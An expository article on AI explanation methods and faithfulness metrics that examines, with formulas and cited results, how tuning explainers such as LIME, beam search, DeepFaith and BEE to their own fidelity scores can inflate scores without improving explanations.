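# The risks of tuning AI explanation methods to their own fidelity scores

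## Explanations, the scores they get, and how they are revised

An explanation method, or explainer, is a procedure that takes a machine-learning model and one of its inputs and returns an account of why the model produced its output. A clinician might use one to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer might use one to find the spurious feature behind an error. US law requires creditors who turn down a loan application to give the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes researchers' proposals to generate these notices with explanation methods.

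All these uses depend on the explanation matching what the model did. Developers estimate the match with a numerical score, and they commonly revise an explanation method until its score goes up. Sometimes these revisions improve the explanations too, but sometimes they raise the score without making the explanations match the model any more closely.

### Kinds of explanation

Much of the research is about feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a number for its importance. A saliency map displays these numbers over an image.

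The simplest way to get the numbers is to take the gradient: the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. A feature then counts as important if nudging it would move the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what can go wrong with a model of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

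$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the example now gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

Occlusion is cruder. It removes one feature, leaves the rest in place and records how far the output moves. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory: add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each feature with the average change it makes on arrival. If $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the output to expect when only the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ gets

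$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The number of terms doubles with every added feature, so in practice software estimates the sum.

LIME, from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), makes many copies of the input with parts missing and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, counting the copies nearest the original most. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. The linear model is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and offered as its explanation. Decision trees and lists of rules can also be surrogates.

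A rationale is a subset of the input, such as a few words, presented as the reason for the output without numerical scores. Some systems are designed to produce rationales, with one component that selects words and another that makes the prediction from those words alone. Keeping only the $k$ highest-scoring words also turns a feature attribution into a rationale. In a free-text explanation, the kind most familiar to chatbot users, the model or a separate generator writes a sentence or paragraph giving reasons.

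### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them reflect the reasoning of the model whose decision they explain. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

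An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, since highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious, but the highlights would have no connection to how the model works.

People can check a classifier's accuracy by labelling the test images, but they can't write a similar answer key for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations right or wrong would not need the explanations. Asking people which parts of an input *ought* to matter doesn't help, because their answers record human reasoning, and the model may have used different evidence, such as the grass around a cow.

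Observing the model's behaviour also doesn't settle whether an explanation is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors caused by the test's changes to the input from errors in the model or the explanation method. They turned to axioms instead, but these also leave room for choice. For example, suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Both sets of attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either one somewhat subjective.

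### Scores for faithfulness

In place of an answer key, researchers use proxies. Most rest on one idea: if a feature mattered to the model, changing it should change the output. The standard pair for text comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), whose *ERASER* benchmark brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. Write $m(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on input $x$, and $r$ for the rationale. Then

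$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the rationale goes, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when *only* the rationale stays, so lower is better, which is easy to get backwards given the name.

Suppose a sentiment model gives a sentence a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explainer picks out two words as the rationale. The probability falls to 0.35 when those words are removed and to 0.80 when only they are kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. These scores suggest that the model relied mostly on the two words. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the probability rose when the rationale was removed, which is evidence against the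 rationale.

A rationale's length strongly affects its scores. A rationale consisting of the entire sentence has a sufficiency of exactly 0 but explains nothing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the length of a rationale taken from an attribution at the average length of the human-marked ones in the same dataset, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Both scores remain in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a version that counts how often the predicted label changes and ignores how far confidence drops.

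For images the equivalents are deletion and insertion curves, from *RISE* by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018). Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of importance, most important first, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. Insertion begins with a blank or blurred canvas and adds the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under its curve. If $x_{-t}$ is the image without its top-ranked fraction $t$ of pixels and $x_{+t}$ is the canvas with only that fraction filled in,

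$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 m(x_{-t})\,dt, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 m(x_{+t})\,dt$$

A good saliency map makes the first curve collapse early and the second rise early, so low deletion and high insertion are better.

These scores use only the *order* of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) define in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, uses the numbers as well. It treats the attribution $\Phi$ as a forecast of how far the output will move when the input changes by a random amount $I$, and takes the average squared error of the forecast:

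$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

If the attribution implies that deleting a word will lower the output by 0.3 and the output in fact falls by 0.5, that deletion adds a squared error of 0.04 to the average. A lower average is better. The choice of random changes largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient, occlusion and the Shapley value each achieve the lowest possible infidelity under some choice of changes (for the gradient, in the limit of tiny changes to one feature at a time; the other two need rescaling by the input). Shanklin and colleagues also show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

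Surrogates have a more direct test, because a surrogate makes predictions of its own. Its fidelity is how closely those predictions match the original model's, either as a percentage of agreeing decisions or as a squared gap over inputs $x'$ from the neighbourhood $N_x$ of the one in question:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\big]$$

Here $g$ is the surrogate, and a smaller gap is better. LIME minimises a weighted version of this gap separately for each input it explains, so it is tuned to a fidelity score from the outset.

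Free-text explanations are harder to score because they don't mark words in the input that can be deleted. In one procedure, which *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts from earlier work, the model classifies a question with its own explanation as context. It then edits the explanation as little as possible so that it would support a different answer. In a fresh session, the model classifies the question again with the edited explanation. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. The test measures whether the model follows an explanation it is given, but does not show that the explanation describes how the model first reached its answer.

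### Scores for sparsity and plausibility

Sparsity is how few features, words or units an explanation uses. Ribeiro and colleagues count the non-zero weights in the linear model and cap the count at a number $K$ that a reader can take in. They suggest using depth for a decision tree. The natural measure for a rationale is its length as a share of the input. Sparsity conflicts with faithfulness because a three-word explanation can't be faithful to a model that used forty words.

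Plausibility scores compare an explanation with what people marked. DeYoung and colleagues use three such scores. Token F1 combines precision (the share of the selected words that people also marked) with recall (the share of the marked words that the explainer found). IOU F1 compares whole passages and counts a match when the overlap divided by the union exceeds 0.5. If people marked four words and the explainer selected three, two of them shared, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and token F1 is 0.57, but overlap over union is only 2/5, so the passage doesn't count as a match. The third score, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), handles attributions without a cut-off and is high when the human-marked words rank near the top. For images, Petsiuk and colleagues use the pointing game, which counts a hit when the most important pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the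 object.

On the movie reviews in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention, the weights that a network uses internally to combine its input words. The classifier was built on BERT, a small language model by present standards. Attention agreed better with the human markings, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, but LIME had the better comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129. A developer who tuned for agreement with people would therefore have picked attention, even though the words it highlighted had less effect on the model's predictions.

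### The revision loop

Developers have always adjusted explainers by hand until the results looked right. Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022) automated the process in *Why Should I Choose You?*, which presents a framework named AutoXAI. Their illustration is a physician who uses a neural network to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The physician wants explanations that are faithful, stable and short, and a data scientist sets a weight for each of those wishes. The software then goes round a loop:

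1. It produces explanations with an explainer, such as LIME or SHAP, at some initial settings.
2. It scores them on the chosen metrics and combines the scores into one number.
3. It changes the settings, using the scores so far to guess which change will help.
4. It produces and scores explanations again, and repeats until the trials run out.

The target metric is the score that this loop optimizes. Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025) built a similar loop in *o-MEGA* for models that match social media posts to previously fact-checked claims. It searches over eleven explainers and their settings, measuring faithfulness by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and plausibility by overlap with human annotations. Five people supplied the annotations, and 512 pairs of post and claim were usable.

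Occlusion was the recommended method, with an average of 0.819 across faithfulness and plausibility, weighted equally. Its faithfulness score of 0.963 was slightly below those of a gradient-based version of SHAP (0.967) and plain gradients (0.966), but its plausibility score was higher, at 0.675 against 0.627 and 0.621. Because most of the methods scored above 0.94 on faithfulness, the human annotations effectively decided the ranking. That may be what a fact-checking team wants, but it means the recommendation favors the explanations people found most agreeable, among several with nearly equal faithfulness scores.

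A developer revising explanations to improve their scores can change four things, the first of which is the explanation itself. Yeh and colleagues average an attribution with the attributions of nearby inputs, which in most of their experiments made it more stable and reduced its infidelity. A developer can also skip the explainer and search directly for the explanation with the best score.

People more often adjust the explainer's settings, of which there are many. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences between attribution methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what reference to compare with, which path to follow from one to the other, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through the network. Each of these can be tuned against a fidelity score. *EVO-LRP* (2025) tunes the last with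 an evolutionary search aimed at faithfulness, stability and sparsity scores, and the toolkit *PnPXAI* (2025) has a module that tunes explainers against whichever metrics the user selects. *DeepFaith* (2025) goes further and trains a neural network to produce explanations, with a faithfulness objective in its training loss. Even for a single setting, the best value can depend on the metric. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) searched over the coarseness of a saliency map and found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion.

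The score also depends on the metric's settings, which include how many words to remove and what to put in their place. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred canvas for insertion partly because a plain one creates sharp edges that can fool the classifier, and partly because blurring "gives higher scores for all methods". Their comparison stayed fair because they used the blurred canvas for every method. But a developer who switched from a plain canvas to a blurred one between two rounds of the loop would see scores improve even if the explanations hadn't changed.

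Finally, the developer can change the model. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) adds insertion and deletion scores to the model's training objective, so the model learns to behave in ways that fit its saliency maps. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) tests a related penalty on models that a local linear surrogate fits badly, and finds that the resulting models still don't yield sparse explanations. Training a model to be easier to explain is a sensible goal, but it doesn't explain a decision the earlier model already made, such as last month's decision on a loan application.

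### Goodhart's law and two ways to fail

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise it. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, raise it as the main worry about explanations tuned to a score. In this setting, the law covers at least two different failures.

One risk is fitting noise. A score is an estimate from a limited number of inputs, and often from random alterations of those inputs too, so part of it is luck. If fifty settings of an explainer all have a true average score of 0.40, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the fifty will measure about 0.445 on average. A developer who keeps that setting will report an improvement of 0.045 that doesn't exist. On fresh inputs, the score will fall back to around 0.40. Using more data at the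 start would have made the error smaller. The same thing can happen more slowly with public benchmarks. DeYoung and colleagues released ERASER's test sets openly, partly because they did not regard the choice of metrics as settled, and said they hoped to add hidden test data later.

The other failure is exploiting a gap between the score and faithfulness. The score rises and stays high on new inputs, because the explanations have a property that improves the score but is unrelated to how the model reached its output. Yeh and colleagues give the purest example in their analysis of sensitivity, a score for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that is the same for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity, which counts as a perfect score, but it is worthless. More data would not reveal the problem, because the constant explanation would score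 perfectly on that data too.

Comprehensiveness has a less obvious gap. Confidence may drop when the rationale is removed because the rationale was the model's reason, or because a sentence with words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training. Searching for large drops doesn't distinguish between these causes. Zhou and Shah suggest two symptoms of the problem: the tuned explanation does much worse on closely related metrics, or the words it marks as important have a large effect only in the particular cut-up sentences the metric used. Detecting either requires a different kind of test from the target metric, such as another metric or a model whose workings the experimenters already know.

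## Searching directly for the explanation that scores best

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure how good an explanation is, it would make more sense for developers to search directly for the highest-scoring explanation than to generate one with LIME or SHAP, which define importance differently, and score it afterwards. Zhou and Shah ran such a search for a sentiment classifier. Their search gets close to the highest possible score, so their experiments also test how serious a problem Goodhart's law is here.

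### Metrics that have a solution

Computing a faithfulness score takes the model, the input and the explanation, and an explainer has access to all of these. Accuracy is different, because computing it takes the true label, which the classifier never gets. Zhou and Shah say that an explanation $e^*$ *solves* a metric $m$ on an input $x$ if

$$m(x, e^*) \ge m(x, e) \quad \text{for every possible explanation } e$$

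Occlusion was already known to get the best possible score on two existing metrics. It defines a word's importance as the drop in the model's confidence when that word alone is removed. One metric, deletion rank correlation, removes each word on its own and correlates the drops in confidence with the attributions. Occlusion's attributions are those drops, so the correlation is always 1. The other metric counts how often the model's decision flips when the top-ranked word is removed. Occlusion's top-ranked word causes the largest drop, so with two classes, removing it flips the decision whenever removing any other single word would. Both results follow from the definitions, without any experiment.

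This says more about the metrics than about occlusion. Take an invented three-word review, "great, superb, tidy", and a model with these outputs:

| Words left in the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| great, superb, tidy | 0.95 |
| superb, tidy | 0.95 |
| great, tidy | 0.95 |
| great, superb | 0.90 |
| great (or superb) alone | 0.88 |
| tidy alone | 0.60 |
| none | 0.50 |

Either strong word can stand in for the other, so removing only one changes nothing. Occlusion gives "tidy" 0.05 and the other two words zero. It gets a perfect rank correlation even though it ranks the two words that determine the prediction lowest. Zhou and Shah use a review full of synonyms to make the same criticism of the decision-flip metric. They chose comprehensiveness and sufficiency as their target partly because these metrics remove several words at once.

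### The beam search

Their target is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with each term averaged over every rationale length from no words to the whole sentence. Only the order of the words affects it. The sentences in their data average 19 words, and 19 words have about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ possible orders, far too many to try. But the target is a sum over rationale lengths, so an order that is only partly filled in already has a partial score. Beam search exploits this by keeping a fixed number $B$ of promising partial orders and extending them one word at a time:

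1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend every kept order with each unused word in turn, as the next most important.
3. For each extended order, run the model with the chosen words removed and again with only those words present, and add the result to the running score.
4. Keep the $B$ orders with the highest running scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every word has a place. The best remaining order is the explanation.

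A final step shifts the rank numbers, without changing their order, so that words counting against the prediction get negative values as far as possible.

The three-word review shows why $B$ matters, even if we score only comprehensiveness. With $B = 1$, the search picks "tidy" first because it is the only word whose deletion has an effect on its own, and the search ends with an average drop of 0.14. With $B = 2$, the search can also keep "great" as a candidate, although deleting it alone has no effect. In the second round, it finds that deleting "great" and "superb" together causes a drop of 0.35, and it ends with an average drop of 0.20, the highest possible for any order.

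The number of candidates grows with the square of the text's length. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies the search with $B = 10$ to language models trained to handle masked words, and reports that it isn't feasible on long texts such as the IMDB film reviews. A 200-word review would need roughly 200,000 runs of the model.

### How the search did on a sentiment model

Zhou and Shah ran the search with $B = 100$ on a RoBERTa model (a 2019 relative of BERT) that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The search optimised the score in the first column of results below, without access to the other three.

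| Explainer | Comprehensiveness − sufficiency (higher is better) | Decision flips when the top word goes (higher) | Share of words removed before a flip (lower) | Deletion rank correlation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 |
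| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Plain gradient | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Random order | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

The search beat LIME on the target score, and also on comprehensiveness (0.740 against 0.682) and sufficiency (0.020 against 0.033, where lower is better). It was also fast on sentences this short. With a beam of one, it reached a target score of 0.697 in 0.38 seconds, while LIME took 4.75 seconds to reach 0.649.

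On the other metrics, the search ranked first once and third twice, behind occlusion (which is guaranteed the best score on those two) and LIME. Zhou and Shah also tried a fourth, insertion rank correlation, which is higher when the model's confidence climbs steadily as words are put back from least to most important. The random order scored highest at 0.599, and the search scored 0.423. Zhou and Shah argue that the metric is broken. A word that counts *against* the prediction belongs at the bottom of the ranking, so it goes back in early and lowers confidence before the supporting words raise it. A good ranking therefore produces a U-shaped curve, while a random one comes closer to a steady climb.

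Zhou and Shah then checked whether the search ranked some words highly because of their effect in one particular cut-up sentence. If it did this for many words, slightly shuffling the order should ruin the score. They added random noise to each word's rank, with a standard deviation of up to 4 places. The search's scores fell slightly faster than the other explainers' on comprehensiveness and on the share of words removed before the prediction flipped, but it was still ahead on both at the highest noise level.

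Zhou and Shah also compared the attributions with people's ratings of each word, from very negative to very positive. The search's attributions matched the ratings more closely than those from every explainer except LIME. This is evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on the words people find emotive, which Zhou and Shah state as an assumption.

### Recovering planted words

The remaining experiment used models for which the correct explanation was partly known. Zhou and Shah replaced the sentiment labels with random ones, so the original text no longer predicted the label, and then planted words that did. A model retrained on this data can be accurate only by using the planted words. In one version they added a single word such as "excellent" or "awful" at the start or end of the text. In another they added a whole sentence, and in a third they swapped common words throughout,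 for example using "the" for one label and "a" for the other. They also varied whether one or both classes received planted words.

Most explainers found the single words easily, and the search, LIME and occlusion found them every time. The explainers differed more on the harder cases. The scores here are precision, which for an input with four planted words is the share of those words that appear in the explainer's top four.

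| Explainer | Sentence added, both classes | Sentence added, one class | Words swapped, both classes | Words swapped, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
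| Random order | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The search has a clear lead only where Zhou and Shah added a sentence to one class. They attribute this to what remains after the sentence is deleted. If only positive texts contain an added sentence, deleting it turns a positive text into an ordinary negative one, and the model's confidence drops sharply. If both classes contain one, deleting it leaves a text that belongs to neither class, so the drop in confidence is a poorer guide to which words the model used.

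The mismatch is clearest for the plain gradient, which had a target score of 0.218 against the search's 0.720. Yet with sentences added to both classes, the gradient found slightly more of the planted words than the search (0.70 against 0.67). The lowest-ranked planted word was also, on average, 37% of the way down the gradient's list, against 64% for the search.

### How far this answers Goodhart's law

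Zhou and Shah write that their findings "largely dispel every concern" about optimising the score, and they recommend beam search to practitioners. Their case is good. The winning explanations mostly highlighted words like "stupid" and "worthy", held up under noise, and recovered planted words about as well as the better standard explainers. If the gap between the score and faithfulness were wide and easy for beam search to exploit, the explanations should have failed these tests. For a developer who would otherwise use LIME on short texts, the search looks like a reasonable choice.

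The results on other metrics are weaker support than they appear, though. All of those metrics delete words and measure how the same model's output changes, and Zhou and Shah acknowledge that they share one principle. The search came first on the share of words removed before the prediction flips, but that metric uses the same sequence of shortened sentences as comprehensiveness. LIME beat the search on deletion rank correlation, which deletes words one at a time. The image metrics are similarly related. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, the methods optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion. If deleting words makes one of these metrics misleading, it may well do the same to the others, and agreement among them wouldn't reveal the problem.

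The noise test has a similar limit. If deleting a certain word lowers the model's confidence because it makes *any* sentence an unusual input, the word keeps its effect no matter how much the ranks are shuffled. Zhou and Shah acknowledge in a footnote that their deletions could produce out-of-distribution inputs, and leave the choice of a better method to others.

The planted words were the only check that required information the search could not have used. On this check, the search scored 0.071 above LIME on the target but beat it in only one of the four harder cases, tied in another and lost in two. Maximising the score therefore did little harm in this setting, but it did not consistently help find what the model used.

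Every metric defines an explainer, which outputs whichever explanation scores best. Zhou and Shah argue that every explainer also defines a metric on which it ranks first, which limits what a winning score can prove. This metric is the distance between an explanation and the explainer's own output, so LIME would win on closeness to LIME's output. Zhou and Shah conclude that researchers should evaluate explanations by whether they help people do something useful, such as finding a spurious correlation.

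### The same idea on image pixels

Ordering 19 words gives an optimiser far fewer options than a standard 224 × 224 image, which has about 50,000 pixels, and the same approach has gone wrong on images. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built an optimiser that uses gradients to find masks with the highest insertion score. They then tested whether the highest-scoring maps worked through the same internal features as the original prediction.

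They started with the unaltered image and a late layer of the network, whose channels each respond to some visual pattern. They switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the model's probability for its predicted class, until that probability fell below half its original value. They then measured the insertion score again with those channels still off. An explanation that showed the evidence behind the prediction should have lost much of its score, but the optimised maps kept about 79–82% of theirs. The model was evidently relying on different features to assign the masked images to the predicted class.

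These maps had the highest insertion scores of all the methods compared, but they looked fragmented and noisy. The optimiser could also make the network predict the target class from entirely black images. Zhang and McMillan saw related failures on a vision transformer, so the problem isn't confined to the older convolutional networks in their main experiments. To fix it, they blocked any optimisation step that would push the network's internal activations further from their values on the original image. The resulting maps depended on the original channels again, but had lower insertion scores.

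This means we can't assume that Zhou and Shah's reassuring result carries over to other models and optimisers. It doesn't refute their result, because they used a different kind of data and a much more constrained search.

### Training an explainer against the score

Searching separately for each input is slow, so other researchers use the metrics as loss functions to train a neural network that produces high-scoring explanations in a single pass. Deletion and insertion are hard to use this way because they depend on sorting the pixels. A small change in an attribution usually leaves the order unchanged, so the sort gives no useful gradient. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, replace the sort with a smooth approximation in which a pixel can be partly in the top $k$, and train the explainer through it. They rank regions instead of single pixels, partly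 to suppress what they call pixel-level shortcut artifacts, and vary the grid of regions so that the explainer doesn't overfit to one layout. The need for these precautions suggests that a better deletion score doesn't always mean a better explanation.

*DeepFaith* uses the most metrics. To build its training data, the developers run up to 14 existing explainers on each input, discard near-duplicates, and score the rest on ten faithfulness metrics, including deletion, insertion and a version of infidelity. They keep only the explanations that clear a threshold on all ten. The new explainer first learns to imitate these explanations. Later in training, the emphasis shifts to a second loss, which rewards attributions whose sums over groups of features correlate with the change in the model's output when those groups are removed.

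The developers justify this with a theorem that a single explanation is optimal on all ten metrics, and can therefore stand in for the missing ground truth. But the theorem assumes that some attribution gives the best possible correlation for *every* collection of feature groups, and often no such attribution exists. The three-word review is a counterexample. Removing "tidy" alone lowers the output more than removing "superb" alone, so "tidy" needs the larger attribution. The attributions for "great" and "tidy" must then have a larger sum than those for "great" and "superb". But removing the first pair lowers the output by only 0.07, while removing the second lowers it by 0.35, so no set of three numbers gets both comparisons right. Even where a suitable attribution exists, the theorem doesn't show that it is faithful, only that it is optimal on ten scores that all measure how the output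 changes when features are removed.

The developers tested DeepFaith on 12 combinations of model and dataset covering images, text and tables. They ranked the explainers on each metric and averaged the ranks. DeepFaith had the best average rank every time, between 1.8 and 4.4, although plain occlusion tied with it on both news-classification tasks. The test inputs were separate from the training inputs, so the results show that the explainer can score well on new data. However, the developers had used the same ten metrics to filter its training examples. The paper's only other results are running times and some sample explanations that look sensible, and those samples are evidence of plausibility.

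LIME and Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, ranked poorly partly because of their settings. Each method had only ten altered copies of each input to learn from, which is too few to determine separate weights for dozens of words or image patches.

One of DeepFaith's ablations suggests that an optimiser can't always exploit the score it is given. On retinal scans, the explainer trained with both the imitation and correlation losses had a deletion score of 0.356 (lower is better). Imitation alone gave 0.463, and the correlation loss alone gave 0.830 because training failed to converge. The developers needed good existing explanations to get the direct optimisation started.

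### Small changes to the loss

A slightly crude metric may do little harm if it is used only for grading, but when it becomes a loss function, its exact formula determines which explanations people get. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) let users set weights on faithfulness, robustness and other properties, then compute the explanations that minimise the weighted sum. One of their faithfulness losses is the squared distance between the attribution and the model's gradient. The gradient itself therefore gets a perfect score, even where it is zero, as at $x = 2$ in the one-variable example by Sundararajan and colleagues.

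Robustness here means that different inputs get similar explanations. With $w_n$ for the explanation of input $n$, $g_n$ for the model's gradient there and $\lambda$ for the weight on robustness, a simple version of the problem over $N$ inputs is

$$\min_{w}\; \sum_n \|w_n - g_n\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{n,n'} \|w_n - w_{n'}\|^2$$

which treats all pairs of inputs as equally similar, as Tadesse and colleagues do in their main experiments on fixed sets of inputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

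$$w_n = \bar g + \frac{g_n - \bar g}{1 + 2N\lambda}$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the set. Each explanation moves from the input's own gradient towards the average. Suppose a loan applicant's gradient for income is 1.0, the average in the batch is 0.2, and $2N\lambda = 1$. The reported importance is then 0.6. Put the same applicant in a batch of the same size with an average of −0.4 and it becomes 0.3, though neither the model nor the application has changed. The optimiser has done exactly what the loss asks, but an applicant would have reason to object.

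Tadesse and colleagues also offer a loss that penalises each explanation for its distance from the *most* different one in the set, and report that alternative formulas for a property still gave similar explanations. Three of the same researchers worked on a follow-up, *Optimizing Explanations* (Raedler, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025), which held the faithfulness loss constant and changed only the robustness metric. This time, to the team's surprise, the optimised explanations could differ greatly, especially for inputs with many features. The researchers attribute this to metrics that assess the whole set of explanations together, which can be satisfied overall while individual explanations are inconsistent with their neighbours or plainly undesirable. They recommend metrics that constrain each input separately.

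### Keeping the best of many

A developer can also optimise a score without gradients, by generating many explanations and keeping the one that scores best. *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classifiers. The method is related to integrated gradients and addresses the lack of agreement about which baseline best represents missing information. BEE draws baselines at random from five types, such as blurred versions, constant values and noise, and makes one saliency map from each baseline. A learning procedure run on 5,000 training images finds which types tend to do well on a given metric. For each test image, BEE then makes several maps, normally eight, and returns the one that scores best on that metric. A second version keeps adjusting the mixture of baselines while it works on the test image.

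Barkan and colleagues compared BEE with other explainers on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using eight metrics and five networks, and BEE scored best in every comparison. On a ResNet-101 network, its insertion score was 51.15, against 48.14 for the best rival, and its deletion score was 11.19, against 13.18. But they ran the whole procedure separately for each metric and kept the map that scored best on it, so the eight scores in BEE's row of the table may come from different maps of the same image. The baseline that won most often also differed by metric, with noise centred on the original activations winning most often for insertion and uniform noise for deletion.

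So BEE, like DeepFaith, was evaluated only on metrics it had been tuned to. The evidence for BEE is somewhat weaker than for DeepFaith, because BEE uses the test image's own score to choose the map it reports. Barkan and colleagues repeated the evaluation with other ways of masking the image and saw the same trends, but that changes only a setting of the metrics. They could have taken the map chosen for its insertion score and scored it on deletion or one of the other six metrics. They mention explanations that do well on several metrics at once as future work. In machine translation, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for tuning and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones, and warn that it makes people overoptimistic.

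### How much selection adds to a score

The earlier figure for the best of fifty equally good settings comes from a general formula. For $n$ candidates with the same true score $\mu$ and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected score of the apparent winner is

$$\mu + c_n\sigma, \qquad c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

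where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.02$:

| Candidates tried | $c_n$ | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.065 |

The first ten tries inflate the best score by 0.03, and the next ninety add only 0.02. A standard error of 0.02 is ordinary. For example, an average over 225 inputs has that error if scores vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.3.

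The real inflation is usually smaller, because two of these assumptions often fail. Developers tend to score all their candidates on the same inputs, so the errors are correlated and partly cancel when the candidates are compared. If the correlation is 0.75, the apparent gain from 100 candidates halves to 0.025. Candidates also differ in quality. If the errors are independent but the true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 100 will appear to be about 0.071 above average, and half of that lead will be a real improvement.

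This calculation applies when a score is an estimate, either because it is averaged over sampled inputs to choose a setting for future use or because the metric, like infidelity, draws random alterations. It doesn't apply to Zhou and Shah's average of 0.720, because comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is the same on every run for a fixed model and sentence, and the search starts afresh on each sentence. The 0.720 is therefore the explanations' actual average score, and similar sentences should give a similar average.

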